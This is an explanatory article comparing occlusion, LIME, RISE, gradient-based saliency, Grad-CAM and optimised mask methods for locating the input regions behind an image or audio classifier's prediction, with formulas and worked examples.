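# Finding the input regions behind a neural network's prediction: occlusion, gradient saliency and feature-inversion masks compared

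## What an input mask is and what it is meant to show

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sound recording, and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, with no explanation. One common way to explain a prediction is to mark the parts of the input that drove it, such as the pixels behind the label "polar bear" or the stretch of a recording behind the label "singing". Researchers find those parts in three main ways. Occlusion covers a region, reruns the network and measures how far the score falls. Gradient saliency differentiates the score with respect to the input. Mask methods compute an overlay that keeps some of the input and replaces the rest, either by optimising the network's output or by working back from its internal activations.

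*Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) gives the example of a dataset in which "polar bear" is the only class whose pictures contain snow. A classifier can reach 100% accuracy on that class by detecting snow and ignoring the bear. Test accuracy will not reveal this shortcut, because the test photographs of bears also contain snow, but reliably marking the pixels behind the prediction would.

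All of these methods explain a single prediction by a trained network. Du, Liu and Hu (2018), in *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning*, call this post-hoc local explanation. "Post-hoc" distinguishes it from building models that are readable from the start, such as decision trees, and "local" distinguishes it from attempts to describe everything a model has learned. A finding about one photograph therefore may not hold for another. The finding also describes only the network's behaviour. For example, a map over a brain scan marks the pixels that affected the classifier's tumour score, which may not be where the tumour is.

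### The classifier as a function

A trained classifier is a function f whose input x is a list of d numbers. For a colour photograph, these are the red, green and blue values of every pixel. For sound, they usually form a spectrogram, a grid with time along one axis and frequency along the other, where each cell (called a bin) holds the strength of the sound at that time and frequency. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018), in *What are You Listening to?*, studied a network that detects singing in music. Its input is about 1.6 seconds of audio, represented as a grid of 115 time steps by 80 frequency bands. The network processes this grid much as an image network processes a picture, so the same explanation methods work for both.

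The network computes f in layers, each working on the output of the one before. Most of the networks in this literature are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides many small filters across its input, and each filter produces one channel of output. A feature map is the grid of activations in one channel for one input. Du, Liu and colleagues (2018) note in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* that the last pooling layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier, has 256 channels with feature maps of 6 by 6 cells. Each cell therefore covers a large patch of the photograph. Early layers respond to corners and textures, middle layers to parts such as faces and legs, and late layers to whole objects or scenes.

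The last layer produces one unbounded number per class, the logit z. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Here p_c is the softmax probability of class c. Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain the logit in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, while Du, Liu and colleagues explain the probability. The difference can matter because the probability depends on every class's logit, so covering a region may lower the probability of "dog" only by raising the logit of "cat". The term "class score" covers both the logit and the probability.

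### Maps, masks and fills

An attribution map gives each part of the input a number meant to measure how much that part contributed to the class score. Sarpong and Commey allow negative numbers for parts that count against the class, while others keep the scale between 0 and 1. The map usually appears as a heatmap laid over the picture.

A mask is also an array of numbers, one per input element and each between 0 and 1, but it acts on the input. The formula is

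Φ(x, m) = x ⊙ m + p ⊙ (1 − m)

where x is the input, m the mask, p the fill, and ⊙ means multiplication element by element. Take a photograph of a dog on a lawn, with a mask equal to 1 over the dog, 0 over the lawn and something in between along the dog's outline. Inside the dog the formula returns the original pixels, since the fill there gets a weight of zero. Over the lawn it returns the fill. Along the outline it returns a mixture, in the proportion that the mask sets. With plain grey as the fill, the outcome is a dog on a grey background. The experimenter feeds this picture to the network and compares f(Φ(x, m)) with f(x). Replacing m by 1 − m gives the opposite picture, a lawn with a dog-shaped grey hole.

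Values between 0 and 1 let gradient descent improve a mask through many small adjustments, which a mask limited to 0 and 1 would not allow. If a method needs a binary mask, a threshold at the end turns the values into zeros and ones. A finished mask can also serve as an attribution map, but the reader has to know whether high or low values mark the important pixels. If the method looked for pixels to delete, the important ones have values near 0, so Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, display 1 minus the mask.

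The fill is needed because most networks accept only inputs of a fixed size and cannot represent a missing part, so whatever is removed has to be replaced with something else. The problem is widespread. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) counts 26 explanation methods that simulate the removal of input features, and it defines each method by three choices: how it removes features, what model behaviour it measures and how it summarises the results.

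For images, four kinds of fill are common.

- A constant: zero, or the average colour of the training images.
- Random noise, independent from pixel to pixel.
- A blurred copy of the same image. In Fong and Vedaldi's version the mask value sets the width of the blur at each pixel, so their formula differs slightly from the mixture above.
- Generated content. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), a second network receives the image and a binary mask and supplies the missing region.

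No way of filling in the masked region is neutral. Dabkowski and Gal point out that a green patch may act as evidence for grass and so raise the score of animals that tend to appear on grass, such as giraffes. Grey patches produce pictures unlike ordinary photographs. Blur avoids hard edges but removes little from a picture that is already smooth, such as one of a seashore. A generative model gives more natural pictures, but the explanation of one network then depends on another.

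Sound needs its own fills. In *Reliable Local Explanations for Machine Listening*, Mishra, Benetos and colleagues (2020) propose five for spectrograms: zero, the smallest value in the dataset, the smallest value in the excerpt, the excerpt's mean, and noise. They chose the first three to approximate silence and the other two to give sound without structure, and the explanations changed with the fill. Another option is to average the network's output over many replacements drawn from a reference distribution, but someone still has to choose the distribution. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. A map made with a grey fill describes how the network's response to the photograph differs from its response to a grey one.

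### Enough, needed, or sensitive

A heatmap that highlights a dog's head could mean three different things. The head may be enough for the prediction, so that the network still outputs "dog" when everything else is removed. The head may be necessary, so that the prediction fails without it. Or the class score may be locally sensitive to the head, changing quickly when its pixels change slightly. People tend to assume that a heatmap shows all three.

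*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) makes the first two precise. It defines f_S(x) as the average output when the elements in a set S are kept and the others are replaced with draws from a reference distribution. The set is sufficient, within a tolerance ε, if f_S(x) is within ε of the original output f(x). It is necessary if replacing it and keeping everything else brings the average output within ε of the baseline, which is the average output when the whole input is replaced. The full image trivially passes both tests, so methods look for small sets. Dabkowski and Gal use the terms "smallest sufficient region" and "smallest destroying region", and Fong and Vedaldi use "preservation" and "deletion".

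The region sufficient for a prediction can differ from the region whose removal destroys it. In a photograph of seals, Dabkowski and Gal found that a tiny region, part of one animal's face with its whiskers, was enough to make the classifier over 90% confident. The destroying region was much larger because it had to remove the evidence for every seal in the picture. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) gives a different kind of example, in which a dog's head was sufficient for the class "English springer", while its body was necessary but not sufficient.

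The necessary and sufficient sets must overlap if f(x) and the baseline are more than 2ε apart and a sufficient set stays sufficient when more of the image is restored. Suppose they did not overlap. Removing the necessary set would then leave the sufficient set untouched, so the output would stay within ε of f(x). By the definition of necessity, the output would also fall to within ε of the baseline, but it cannot be that close to both values. The sets must also overlap if, instead of the condition on sufficient sets, a necessary set stays necessary when more of the image is removed.

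That premise can fail for real classifiers. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows a photograph that a ResNet-50 network labels "ladybug". A small set of its pixels is enough to produce that label. Adding a few more pixels from the photograph (the paper gives the number as both 10 and 20) changes the label to a kind of newt, but the network labels the complete photograph "ladybug" again.

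"Enough" also has a weak and a strong reading. Kelly and Chockler's basic definition requires only that the top label stay the same. In their photograph of a washbasin, a small set of pixels kept the label, but with a confidence of 0.04, against 0.6 for the whole image. A definition that required the same score would reject that set. Similarly, "needed" can mean that removing the region changes the label or that removing it lowers the score to the baseline. Two methods for finding the necessary pixels may therefore disagree without either being wrong.

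Local sensitivity differs from the effect of removing part of the image. The derivative of the class score with respect to a pixel describes an infinitesimal change to that pixel with the others held fixed, whereas removal is a large change, often to thousands of pixels at once. When the softmax probability is already close to 1, its derivative can be close to zero everywhere, even over an object whose removal would change the prediction.

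### Four criteria for comparing methods

The computation needed to explain a prediction can be measured in runs of the network or in seconds, and includes any preparation beforehand. Some methods repeat hundreds of optimisation steps for each input. Others train an auxiliary network once and then explain each new input almost immediately, so which method needs less computation depends on how many predictions one wants to explain.

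Granularity is the size of the smallest input unit that a method can score separately: a single pixel or bin, a square patch, or a cell of a coarse grid. This unit can be coarser than the resolution of the finished picture. For one of their networks, Fong and Vedaldi optimise a mask of 28 by 28 values and enlarge it to the size of the photograph, so neighbouring pixels do not receive independent scores. Finer units are not always better. In their 2018 work on singing, Mishra and colleagues prefer regions to single bins, partly because maps of single bins are noisy and partly because nobody can listen to an isolated bin.

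Faithfulness is how well a map or mask reflects what the network's output depends on. It is easily confused with plausibility, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines as how convincing an explanation is to people. A correct map for the snow detector would cover the snow and look like a failure of the method, while almost anyone would accept a false map that outlined the bear. A method can produce a convincing outline using little information from the network, because the photograph itself contains the bear's edges. Smoothness penalties, which mask methods use to keep out odd high-frequency patterns, also favour compact blobs that resemble objects, whether or not the network's evidence has that shape. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case where explanations have legal consequences.

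Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Fong and Vedaldi propose treating an explanation as a rule that predicts the network's output on altered inputs, and measuring faithfulness by the rule's error. This makes explanations testable, but the result depends on which alterations one uses. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) warns against judging explanations by plausibility alone, and advises researchers not to claim faithfulness for deep networks while its ground truth remains an open question, which it still is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on text models, observes that the available tests are proxies with different assumptions, and that their results vary across tasks and models.

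A map is useful if it helps a person do something better, such as predict the network's next answer or notice that it relies on snow. Du, Liu and Hu expect explanations to increase end users' trust and to help developers see why a model might fail. Trust alone is a doubtful measure, since a misleading map of a bad classifier can also raise it. A faithful map may still be of little use. For example, Dabkowski and Gal say that even a person would struggle to recognise the patch of face on which the seal classifier was over 90% confident.

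## How occlusion and gradient saliency score an input

Occlusion needs only the network's output, whereas gradient saliency requires access to the network's weights.

### Covering one region at a time

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to know whether their image classifier recognised objects or relied on the surrounding scene. They slid a grey square over test photographs and watched how the output changed. The procedure has four steps.

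1. Run the network on the complete photograph and note the score of the class to be explained.
2. Cover a square in one corner with grey and run the network again.
3. Record how far the score has fallen.
4. Move the square by a fixed number of pixels, called the stride, and repeat until it has crossed the whole photograph.

Let m_u be a mask that equals 0 inside the square at position u and 1 everywhere else. With Φ as the masking formula given earlier, the result for that position is

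A(u) = f_c(x) − f_c(Φ(x, m_u))

where f_c is the score of class c. A large positive value means that the square hid evidence for the class, and a negative value means that it hid something that counted against it. Zeiler and Fergus plotted the remaining probability instead of the fall, so low values mark the important places in their maps.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square hid the dog's face. If the ball was still in view, the top label became "tennis ball". The strongest feature map does not necessarily determine the label. In a photograph of a car, the strongest map in the network's fifth layer responded to text on the car, but the class score depended most on the wheel.

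The size of the square limits the detail in the map. In a later comparison, *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64-by-64-pixel square and a stride of 8 pixels on photographs 224 pixels wide. This gives 21 by 21 positions, but adjacent squares share seven-eighths of their area, so their scores tend to be similar. If the class score depends on a detail ten pixels wide, every square that covers the detail lowers the score, and the map shows a blob roughly as large as the square. The blob stays about that size with a shorter stride, though it looks smoother.

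A smaller square gives a sharper map but may hide too little. Petsiuk and colleagues remark that a good classifier can often use the surroundings to compensate for a small blurred region. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) describes a variant that fills the square with random pixels instead of grey.

Covering one region at a time also misses evidence that appears twice in the picture. Suppose a photograph shows two dogs on a lawn, and the score for "dog" is 1 if at least one dog is visible and 0 otherwise. Hiding either dog leaves the score at 1, so both dogs get an occlusion score of 0, the same as the lawn.

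### Covering several regions at once

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which hides random combinations of regions. LIME first divides the photograph into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining, similar pixels. It then makes many copies, greys out a random selection of superpixels in each, and runs the network on all of them. Each copy has a vector z′ of ones and zeros that records which superpixels it keeps.

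The next step fits a linear model, w·z′, which predicts the class score by adding up one weight for each visible superpixel. These weights form the attribution map. LIME chooses them to minimise

Σ π(z) (f(z) − w·z′)², with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the altered copies z, D(x, z) is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the influence of distant copies fades. To keep the explanation readable, at most K weights may differ from zero. LIME selects K superpixels with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then refits their weights by ordinary least squares. For one image network, Ribeiro and colleagues set K to 10.

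In the two-dog example, if the dogs are the only superpixels and all four combinations of hidden and visible have equal weight, the best linear fit assigns each dog a weight of 2/3. LIME therefore credits both dogs, while occlusion credits neither. However, the fit is poor, because the linear model predicts 4/3 when both dogs are visible and the true score is 1.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may not be faithful where the network is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest estimating the quality of the fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user. They also concede that superpixels cannot express every kind of evidence. For example, a list of visible patches cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the classifier responds to the tone of the whole picture.

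SoundLIME applies the same procedure to audio. It cuts the input into blocks of time, bands of frequency, or rectangles limited in both, and then minimises

Σ ρ(z) (C(z) − w·z′)² + Δ(w)

Here C is the classifier's output, ρ weights each sample by its distance from the original, and Δ penalizes complicated explanations. In their 2020 study of singing detection, Mishra and colleagues divided each excerpt into ten time segments. The vector (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) stands for an excerpt whose fourth, fifth and eighth segments contain the fill instead of the recording.

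Random sampling makes such explanations unstable. Mishra and colleagues explained each of 400 excerpts five times and counted how many different segments appeared among the three most influential across the five runs. A perfectly stable method would give three. The median fell to four only with 50,000 samples or more. Ten segments allow just 1,024 combinations, so running each combination once would remove the sampling noise.

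RISE, or randomized input sampling for explanation, needs neither segments nor a fitted model. Petsiuk and colleagues multiply the photograph by thousands of random masks and average the resulting class scores separately for each pixel, counting a mask in proportion to how visible it leaves that pixel:

S(λ) = (1 / (N · E[M(λ)])) Σ_i f(x ⊙ M_i) · M_i(λ)

In this formula, λ is a pixel, M_i is the i-th of N masks, and E[M(λ)] is the average mask value at that pixel. Covert and colleagues point out that if the masks contain only zeros and ones, S(λ) estimates the mean prediction over the masks that include the pixel.

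Suppose the masks hide each of the two dogs half the time, independently. The pixels of both dogs then score 1, because a dog is visible whenever they are. The lawn scores 3/4, because at least one dog is visible in three quarters of the masks. So a pixel with no influence still gets a positive score, and only the differences within a RISE map are informative.

Masking single pixels would cover the photograph in speckle, and such slight changes can shift a network's output erratically. RISE therefore draws a coarse 7 by 7 grid of zeros and ones, enlarges it smoothly to slightly more than the size of the photograph, and crops it at a random offset. Each cell is then about 32 pixels wide, with soft edges whose positions vary from mask to mask.

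Petsiuk and colleagues applied RISE to a photograph of several sheep in which a ResNet-50 network also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, and they suggest that the training data contained few black sheep. Other maps had background noise, partly because a finite number of masks only approximates the average.

### Differentiating the class score

The plain gradient map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start with a linear classifier, whose score is S_c(x) = w·x + b. The size of each weight in w shows how strongly the corresponding pixel affects the score. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given photograph x₀ a linear function approximates it:

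S_c(x) ≈ w·x + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂x at x₀

The derivative w has one entry for each colour value of each pixel. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, calculates all the entries in one backward pass by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the score to the pixels. Simonyan and colleagues then take the largest absolute value across the three colour channels to get a single number per pixel.

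Taking absolute values discards the sign of the derivative, which is often hard to interpret in photographs. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give the example of a ball, for which the derivative may be negative if the ball is dark on a bright background and positive if it is white on a dark one, though both are evidence for "ball". The sign is more useful for handwritten digits that are always white on black.

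Fong and Vedaldi object that this reading of the gradient fails for the linear classifier that motivated it. If f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is w for every input, so a photograph of a robin and a photograph of an empty wall would get the same map. That map cannot show where the evidence lies in either photograph. The objection is weaker for a deep network, because its gradient varies between photographs, but Fong and Vedaldi think it helps explain why gradient maps are diffuse and often bright in places with no visible connection to the object.

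They trace the problem to the difference between small changes and removal. One can represent removal by multiplying the photograph by a mask m and differentiating with respect to the mask, starting from a mask of ones:

∂f(x ⊙ m)/∂m at m = 1 equals ∇f(x) ⊙ x

One method multiplies the gradient by the input. For a linear classifier, this gives pixel i the value w_i x_i, which is exactly what the pixel adds to the score. Setting that pixel to zero would lower the score by the same amount, so in this case the method agrees with single-pixel occlusion with a fill of zero.

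Smilkov and colleagues note that when the gradient is multiplied by the input, a pixel with the value 0 can never appear in the map. If 0 encodes black, the map for a black ball on a white background will leave out the ball. The multiplication can also copy edges from the photograph into the map, which then looks sharper than the underlying derivatives.

### Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad

A derivative can also be zero because the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has a single input:

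f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The function ReLU(t) = max(0, t), which most convolutional networks apply after each convolution, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, and so is the gradient times the input, even though x is the only input that could have raised f.

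Integrated gradients avoid the flat region by adding up derivatives along a path. The path runs in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual input x. For a photograph, it is a series of copies that brighten gradually from black to the original. The attribution of element i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where α is the fraction of the path already covered. In the example with x′ = 0 and x = 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The integral is 1/2, and multiplying it by 2 gives an attribution of 1, the full rise in the score.

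In general the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a few dozen or a few hundred points, and if the attributions do not add up to this difference, the user should take more points.

Integrated gradients requires the user to choose a baseline x′, where occlusion requires a fill. Sundararajan and colleagues advise a baseline that contains no signal and that the network scores close to zero, and they use black for images. The factor (x_i − x′_i) is then zero for every black pixel, so a black ball gets no attribution, just as it would under occlusion with a black fill.

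They also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. In one example, the attributions were concentrated on a few lesions, with positive values around the edges and negative values inside. They concluded that the network relies on the boundaries of lesions, although a different baseline might have changed the signs.

SmoothGrad deals with noise instead of flatness. Smilkov and colleagues followed the derivatives for a single pixel while they changed a photograph so slightly that no person could see the difference. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly. They inferred that much of the speckle in gradient maps comes from meaningless local variation, and proposed averaging it away:

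M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σ_i M_c(x + ε_i)

M_c is the ordinary gradient map and each ε_i is a fresh sample of Gaussian noise. The maps looked best when the noise had a standard deviation of 10 to 20% of the pixel value range, and they hardly changed beyond about 50 samples. The same averaging works with integrated gradients and other gradient methods.

The evidence for SmoothGrad in that paper is visual. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 images and judged the maps more coherent, but acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision. If they are, smoothing makes the map less faithful. *AdaptGrad* (2024) objects that the added noise pushes some pixels outside the valid range of values. In its experiment, the proportion of noise this introduced into the maps reached about 12.6%.

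### Guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM

Guided backpropagation, from Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, alters the backward pass itself. When the ordinary gradient reaches a ReLU, it continues only if the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass was positive. Zeiler and Fergus had used a different rule in their deconvolutional network, a tool for projecting activations back to the pixels. There the signal continues only if the backward signal is itself positive. Guided backpropagation requires both:

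R_in = R_out if X > 0 and R_out > 0, and 0 otherwise

X is the ReLU's input on the forward pass, R_out is the signal from the layer above, and R_in is the signal passed down. Because the rule removes negative influences at every layer, the result is no longer the derivative of the class score.

The maps are crisp but depend little on the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) obtained almost identical maps for "tiger cat" and "boxer" from a photograph of a cat and a dog. Such similar maps cannot explain why the network favoured one class over the other.

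Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, stops the backward pass at the last convolutional layer. The feature maps there still record positions in the picture, which the fully connected layers that follow in many networks lose. For each channel k, Grad-CAM averages the derivative of the logit y_c over all cells of the feature map A^k:

α_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y_c/∂A^k_ij

Z is the number of cells. The weight α_k estimates how much channel k matters to class c. The map is then the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

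L_c = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k)

Suppose one channel responds to cats' faces and another to dogs' faces, and the logit for "tiger cat" rises with the cat channel and falls with the dog channel. The sum is then positive over the cat and negative over the dog, and the final ReLU sets the negative values to zero. When Selvaraju and colleagues left out this ReLU, the maps sometimes covered more than the chosen class.

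For the VGG network, Grad-CAM produces a grid of 14 by 14 cells and enlarges it to the size of the photograph. The enlarged map shows which animal counts towards "tiger cat" but not that the stripes matter. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiply it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. The product, Guided Grad-CAM, is detailed and confined to the cat. For the same photograph, the Grad-CAM map alone closely resembled an occlusion map and took far less computation.

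### Vision transformers and models that answer in words

Most of these methods do not depend on convolution. *Explaining What Machines See*, a 2025 review of explanations for object detectors, describes RISE as applicable to any vision model because it uses only inputs and outputs. The same is true of sliding-window occlusion and LIME. Sarpong and Commey's 2026 survey characterises occlusion, LIME and RISE by the perturbations they use, and integrated gradients by its reference and path, without assuming anything about the model's structure.

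A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and passes the vectors through attention layers, where each vector takes in information from the others. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients work as before, since the class score is still a differentiable function of the pixels. Grad-CAM needs feature maps with a spatial layout, so the user first has to arrange the vectors by patch position and treat each component as a channel. Guided backpropagation is less suitable because its rule applies to ReLUs, and most vision transformers use a smoother activation function.

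A multimodal model that takes a picture and text and replies in words has no fixed list of classes, so the user must also choose which output to explain. Petsiuk and colleagues met this problem in 2018 with a captioning network. They used the probability of the next word, given the picture and the words before it:

f(x) = P(w_k | x, w_1, …, w_{k−1})

For the caption "A horse and carriage on a city street", they made one map for "horse" and another for "carriage". They could also map "white", which the caption did not contain. Grad-CAM can also map a chosen word or answer, because y_c can be any differentiable output, including a word in a caption or the answer to a question about a picture. Each map is for one word, with the preceding words held fixed, so a long answer needs either many maps or a rule for combining the words' scores.

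Occlusion and LIME can score the words in a text input by deleting them, but gradient methods can't take a derivative with respect to a word, because a word can't be changed by a small amount. Sundararajan and colleagues calculate integrated gradients for the embedding, the vector that represents each word inside the network, and use a vector of zeros as the baseline. With this method, they found that the name "charles" had become a trigger for "yes or no" in a text network that predicts what type of answer a question requires.

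## How a mask is learned by optimising the classifier's output

Occlusion requires choosing the shape and size of the covered region in advance, and gradient saliency measures only the effect of tiny changes. Fong and Vedaldi combined the two ideas by treating the mask as a set of adjustable numbers and using the derivative of the class score to search for the region whose removal changes that score most.

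### The deletion and preservation objectives

For deletion, gradient descent looks for the mask m that minimises

λ Σ_u (1 − m_u) + f_c(Φ(x, m))

where u runs over the pixels. The first term grows with the number of deleted pixels, and the second is the class score that remains. The weight λ sets the exchange rate between them: deleting one more pixel pays only if it lowers the score by more than λ. For preservation, the objective is

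λ Σ_u m_u − f_c(Φ(x, m))

which charges for every pixel kept and rewards a high score.

In the two-dog example, the best deletion mask covers both dogs if λ is small enough, while the best preservation mask keeps only one. Unlike a single sliding square, a mask can cover any combination of regions.

The search repeats four steps.

1. Apply the current mask to the photograph and run the network.
2. Backpropagate the class score to the masked picture, and from there to the mask.
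3. Add the derivative of the area penalty.
4. Move each mask value slightly in the direction that lowers the objective, keeping it between 0 and 1.

With a constant fill p, the derivative for pixel u is

∂f_c/∂m_u = (x_u − p) · ∂f_c/∂x̃_u, where x̃ = Φ(x, m)

and the dot adds up the three colour channels. If the mask starts at 1 everywhere and the fill is black, the first step uses exactly the gradient multiplied by the input. Later steps take the derivative on pictures that have already lost some of their evidence, so the mask can reflect how regions act together. As with occlusion, a pixel that matches the fill gets no credit: its derivative is zero, and only the penalty affects its mask value.

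### Why the search finds artefacts

For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a mask with one value per pixel has 50,176 adjustable values, which is enough to change a prediction without removing the object. Neural networks react strongly to some faint, finely structured patterns, and gradient descent can produce such a pattern in the mask. In an example from Dabkowski and Gal, a mask makes a change to a photograph of a cat that a person can hardly see, but the classifier no longer classifies it as a "tabby cat".

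Fong and Vedaldi give two examples from GoogLeNet, an image classifier. For a photograph of a cup, they applied all three of their fills together (a constant colour, random noise and blur) and minimised the scores of the top five classes. The resulting mask formed intricate swirls along the rim. For the other photograph, they used only a constant fill, and the mask left a pole intact but cut sharp-edged shapes into the sky. GoogLeNet gave confident predictions for both originals but failed on both altered pictures. If the second mask were read as an attribution map, it would identify the sky as the region behind the prediction.

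Such a mask is accurate in one sense, because it does change the network's prediction. Fong and Vedaldi accept that artefacts explain part of a network's behaviour, but they want to describe its behaviour on ordinary photographs, where these patterns almost never occur. They use four remedies against the artefacts.

The total-variation penalty penalises differences between neighbouring mask values by adding λ₂ Σ_u ‖∇m_u‖^β to the objective, with β = 3. A jump from 0 to 1 between two neighbouring values adds 1 to the sum, while the same rise in four equal steps adds 4 × (1/4)³, or 1/16. Gradual edges therefore add much less to the objective than speckle does.

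A coarse mask has fewer values to optimise. The 28-by-28 grid for GoogLeNet has 784. The method enlarges the grid by a factor of eight in each direction and smooths it with a Gaussian blur, so the mask cannot follow detail much finer than eight pixels.

Each step shifts the mask relative to the photograph by a random offset of up to three pixels. This disrupts patterns that work only when aligned exactly with the pixels, but a mask that covers a whole object still works.

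Blurring the masked region can soften what is in the photograph but cannot add strong contrasts. Filling it with a constant colour or noise produces artefacts more easily because these fills can create sharp edges.

The published settings combine all four remedies. The optimiser is Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, run for 300 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The area weight is 10⁻⁴, the total-variation weight is 10⁻², and the blur has a maximum standard deviation of 10 pixels. The search starts from the smallest blurred disc in the centre of the picture that achieves 99% of the score reduction from blurring the whole picture. The penalty can then shrink the blurred area as long as the score stays low. The mask that cut shapes into the sky was learned with the same learning rate and penalty weights, so the penalties alone do not prevent artefacts when the fill is a constant colour.

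To check whether the finished masks still relied on artefacts, Fong and Vedaldi blurred them further, made them binary and applied them to 5,000 photographs with each of the three fills. The scores fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. A finely tuned pattern would probably have lost its effect after these changes. However, the method produced no clear map for very small objects, which Fong and Vedaldi attribute to the two penalties.

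### Testing what a mask suggests

Anyone can test the prediction a learned mask makes by editing the photograph. Fong and Vedaldi used a photograph labelled "chocolate sauce" that shows a jar of sauce and a spoon, and the mask marked the spoon. When they blurred a box over each object by hand, covering the spoon lowered the score more than covering the jar. They suggest that the training photographs for this class contain more spoons than jars, which seemed true of the ones they looked at. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, a survey by Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2022), describes the case as the detection of a bias in the dataset, but the original evidence consists only of one edited photograph and an informal look at some others.

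In a photograph of a pickup truck, a competing method highlighted the back bumper. Blurring the bumper raised the truck's score from 0.717 to 0.850, while a box placed according to the learned mask lowered it sharply.

Researchers can also use masks to test a hypothesis over many photographs. Fong and Vedaldi noticed that their masks seemed to delete animals' faces more than their feet, so they compared the mask values around eyes and feet in 3,558 photographs. In all 76 animal classes, the average value was lower around the eyes, meaning that the masks deleted more there. Values around the feet were 3.82 times as high as those around the eyes for tigers, but only 1.07 times as high for bison.

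### Fixing the area instead of the penalty weight

The objective adds a class score, an area and a measure of roughness, which have no common unit. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, point out that different weights give different masks, with no clear way to compare them. A small mask might mean that the network needs little evidence, or only that the user gave area a large weight.

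Their alternative is to fix the area and optimise nothing but the score. For a photograph of N pixels and a chosen fraction a, they look for the mask that

maximises f_c(Φ(x, m)) subject to Σ_u m_u = aN

among sufficiently smooth masks. The result answers a plain question: which 10% of the picture, say, gives the highest score when the rest is blurred?

Gradient descent cannot enforce an exact area directly, so Fong and colleagues use a penalty based on sorting. They arrange the mask values in increasing order and compare them with a target list r_a, which contains (1 − a)N zeros followed by aN ones:

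R_a(m) = ‖sort(m) − r_a‖²

Suppose a mask has four values, 0.9, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.1, and the target area is one half. The sorted list is 0.1, 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 and the target is 0, 0, 1, 1, so the penalty, which is the sum of the squared differences, is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.22. A mask whose four values are all 0.5 has the right total area but a penalty of 1. The penalty therefore also pushes the values towards 0 and 1.

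This penalty still needs a weight, but the weight no longer controls the trade-off between the mask's area and the classifier's output. Fong and colleagues set it to 300 and double it twice during 1,600 steps, so that the mask meets the area target almost exactly. Once it does, raising the weight further hardly changes the result.

They build smoothness into the mask instead of penalising roughness. Ordinary blurring replaces each value with an average of its surroundings, which would turn a lone 1 among zeros into a low bump. They replace the average with a maximum:

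m(u) = max_v k(u − v) m̄(v)

Here m̄ is a coarser mask that the search adjusts, and k is a bump that equals 1 at its centre and falls off smoothly. A value of 1 in m̄ stays 1 in m, and m can never change faster than k does. In practice the method uses a softened maximum, because a strict maximum passes a derivative to only one value of m̄ at a time.

The extremal perturbation method measures how much of a photograph the network needs. It computes a separate mask for each of six areas: 5, 10, 20, 40, 60 and 80% of the photograph. It then chooses the smallest area whose masked photograph scores at least as high as the complete one, and the mask for that area is called an extremal perturbation. The score is the logit, and the main network is VGG16. For a porcupine, about 15% of the photograph scored higher than the whole, which can happen when the rest of the photograph lowers the score for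 the class.

Fong and colleagues infer that no smaller mask would reach the threshold. This holds only for smooth masks with a blurred fill, and only if the search found the best mask at every smaller size, which gradient descent cannot guarantee. The six mask sizes are also widely spaced, so if 20% is enough and 10% is not, the true minimum may lie anywhere in between.

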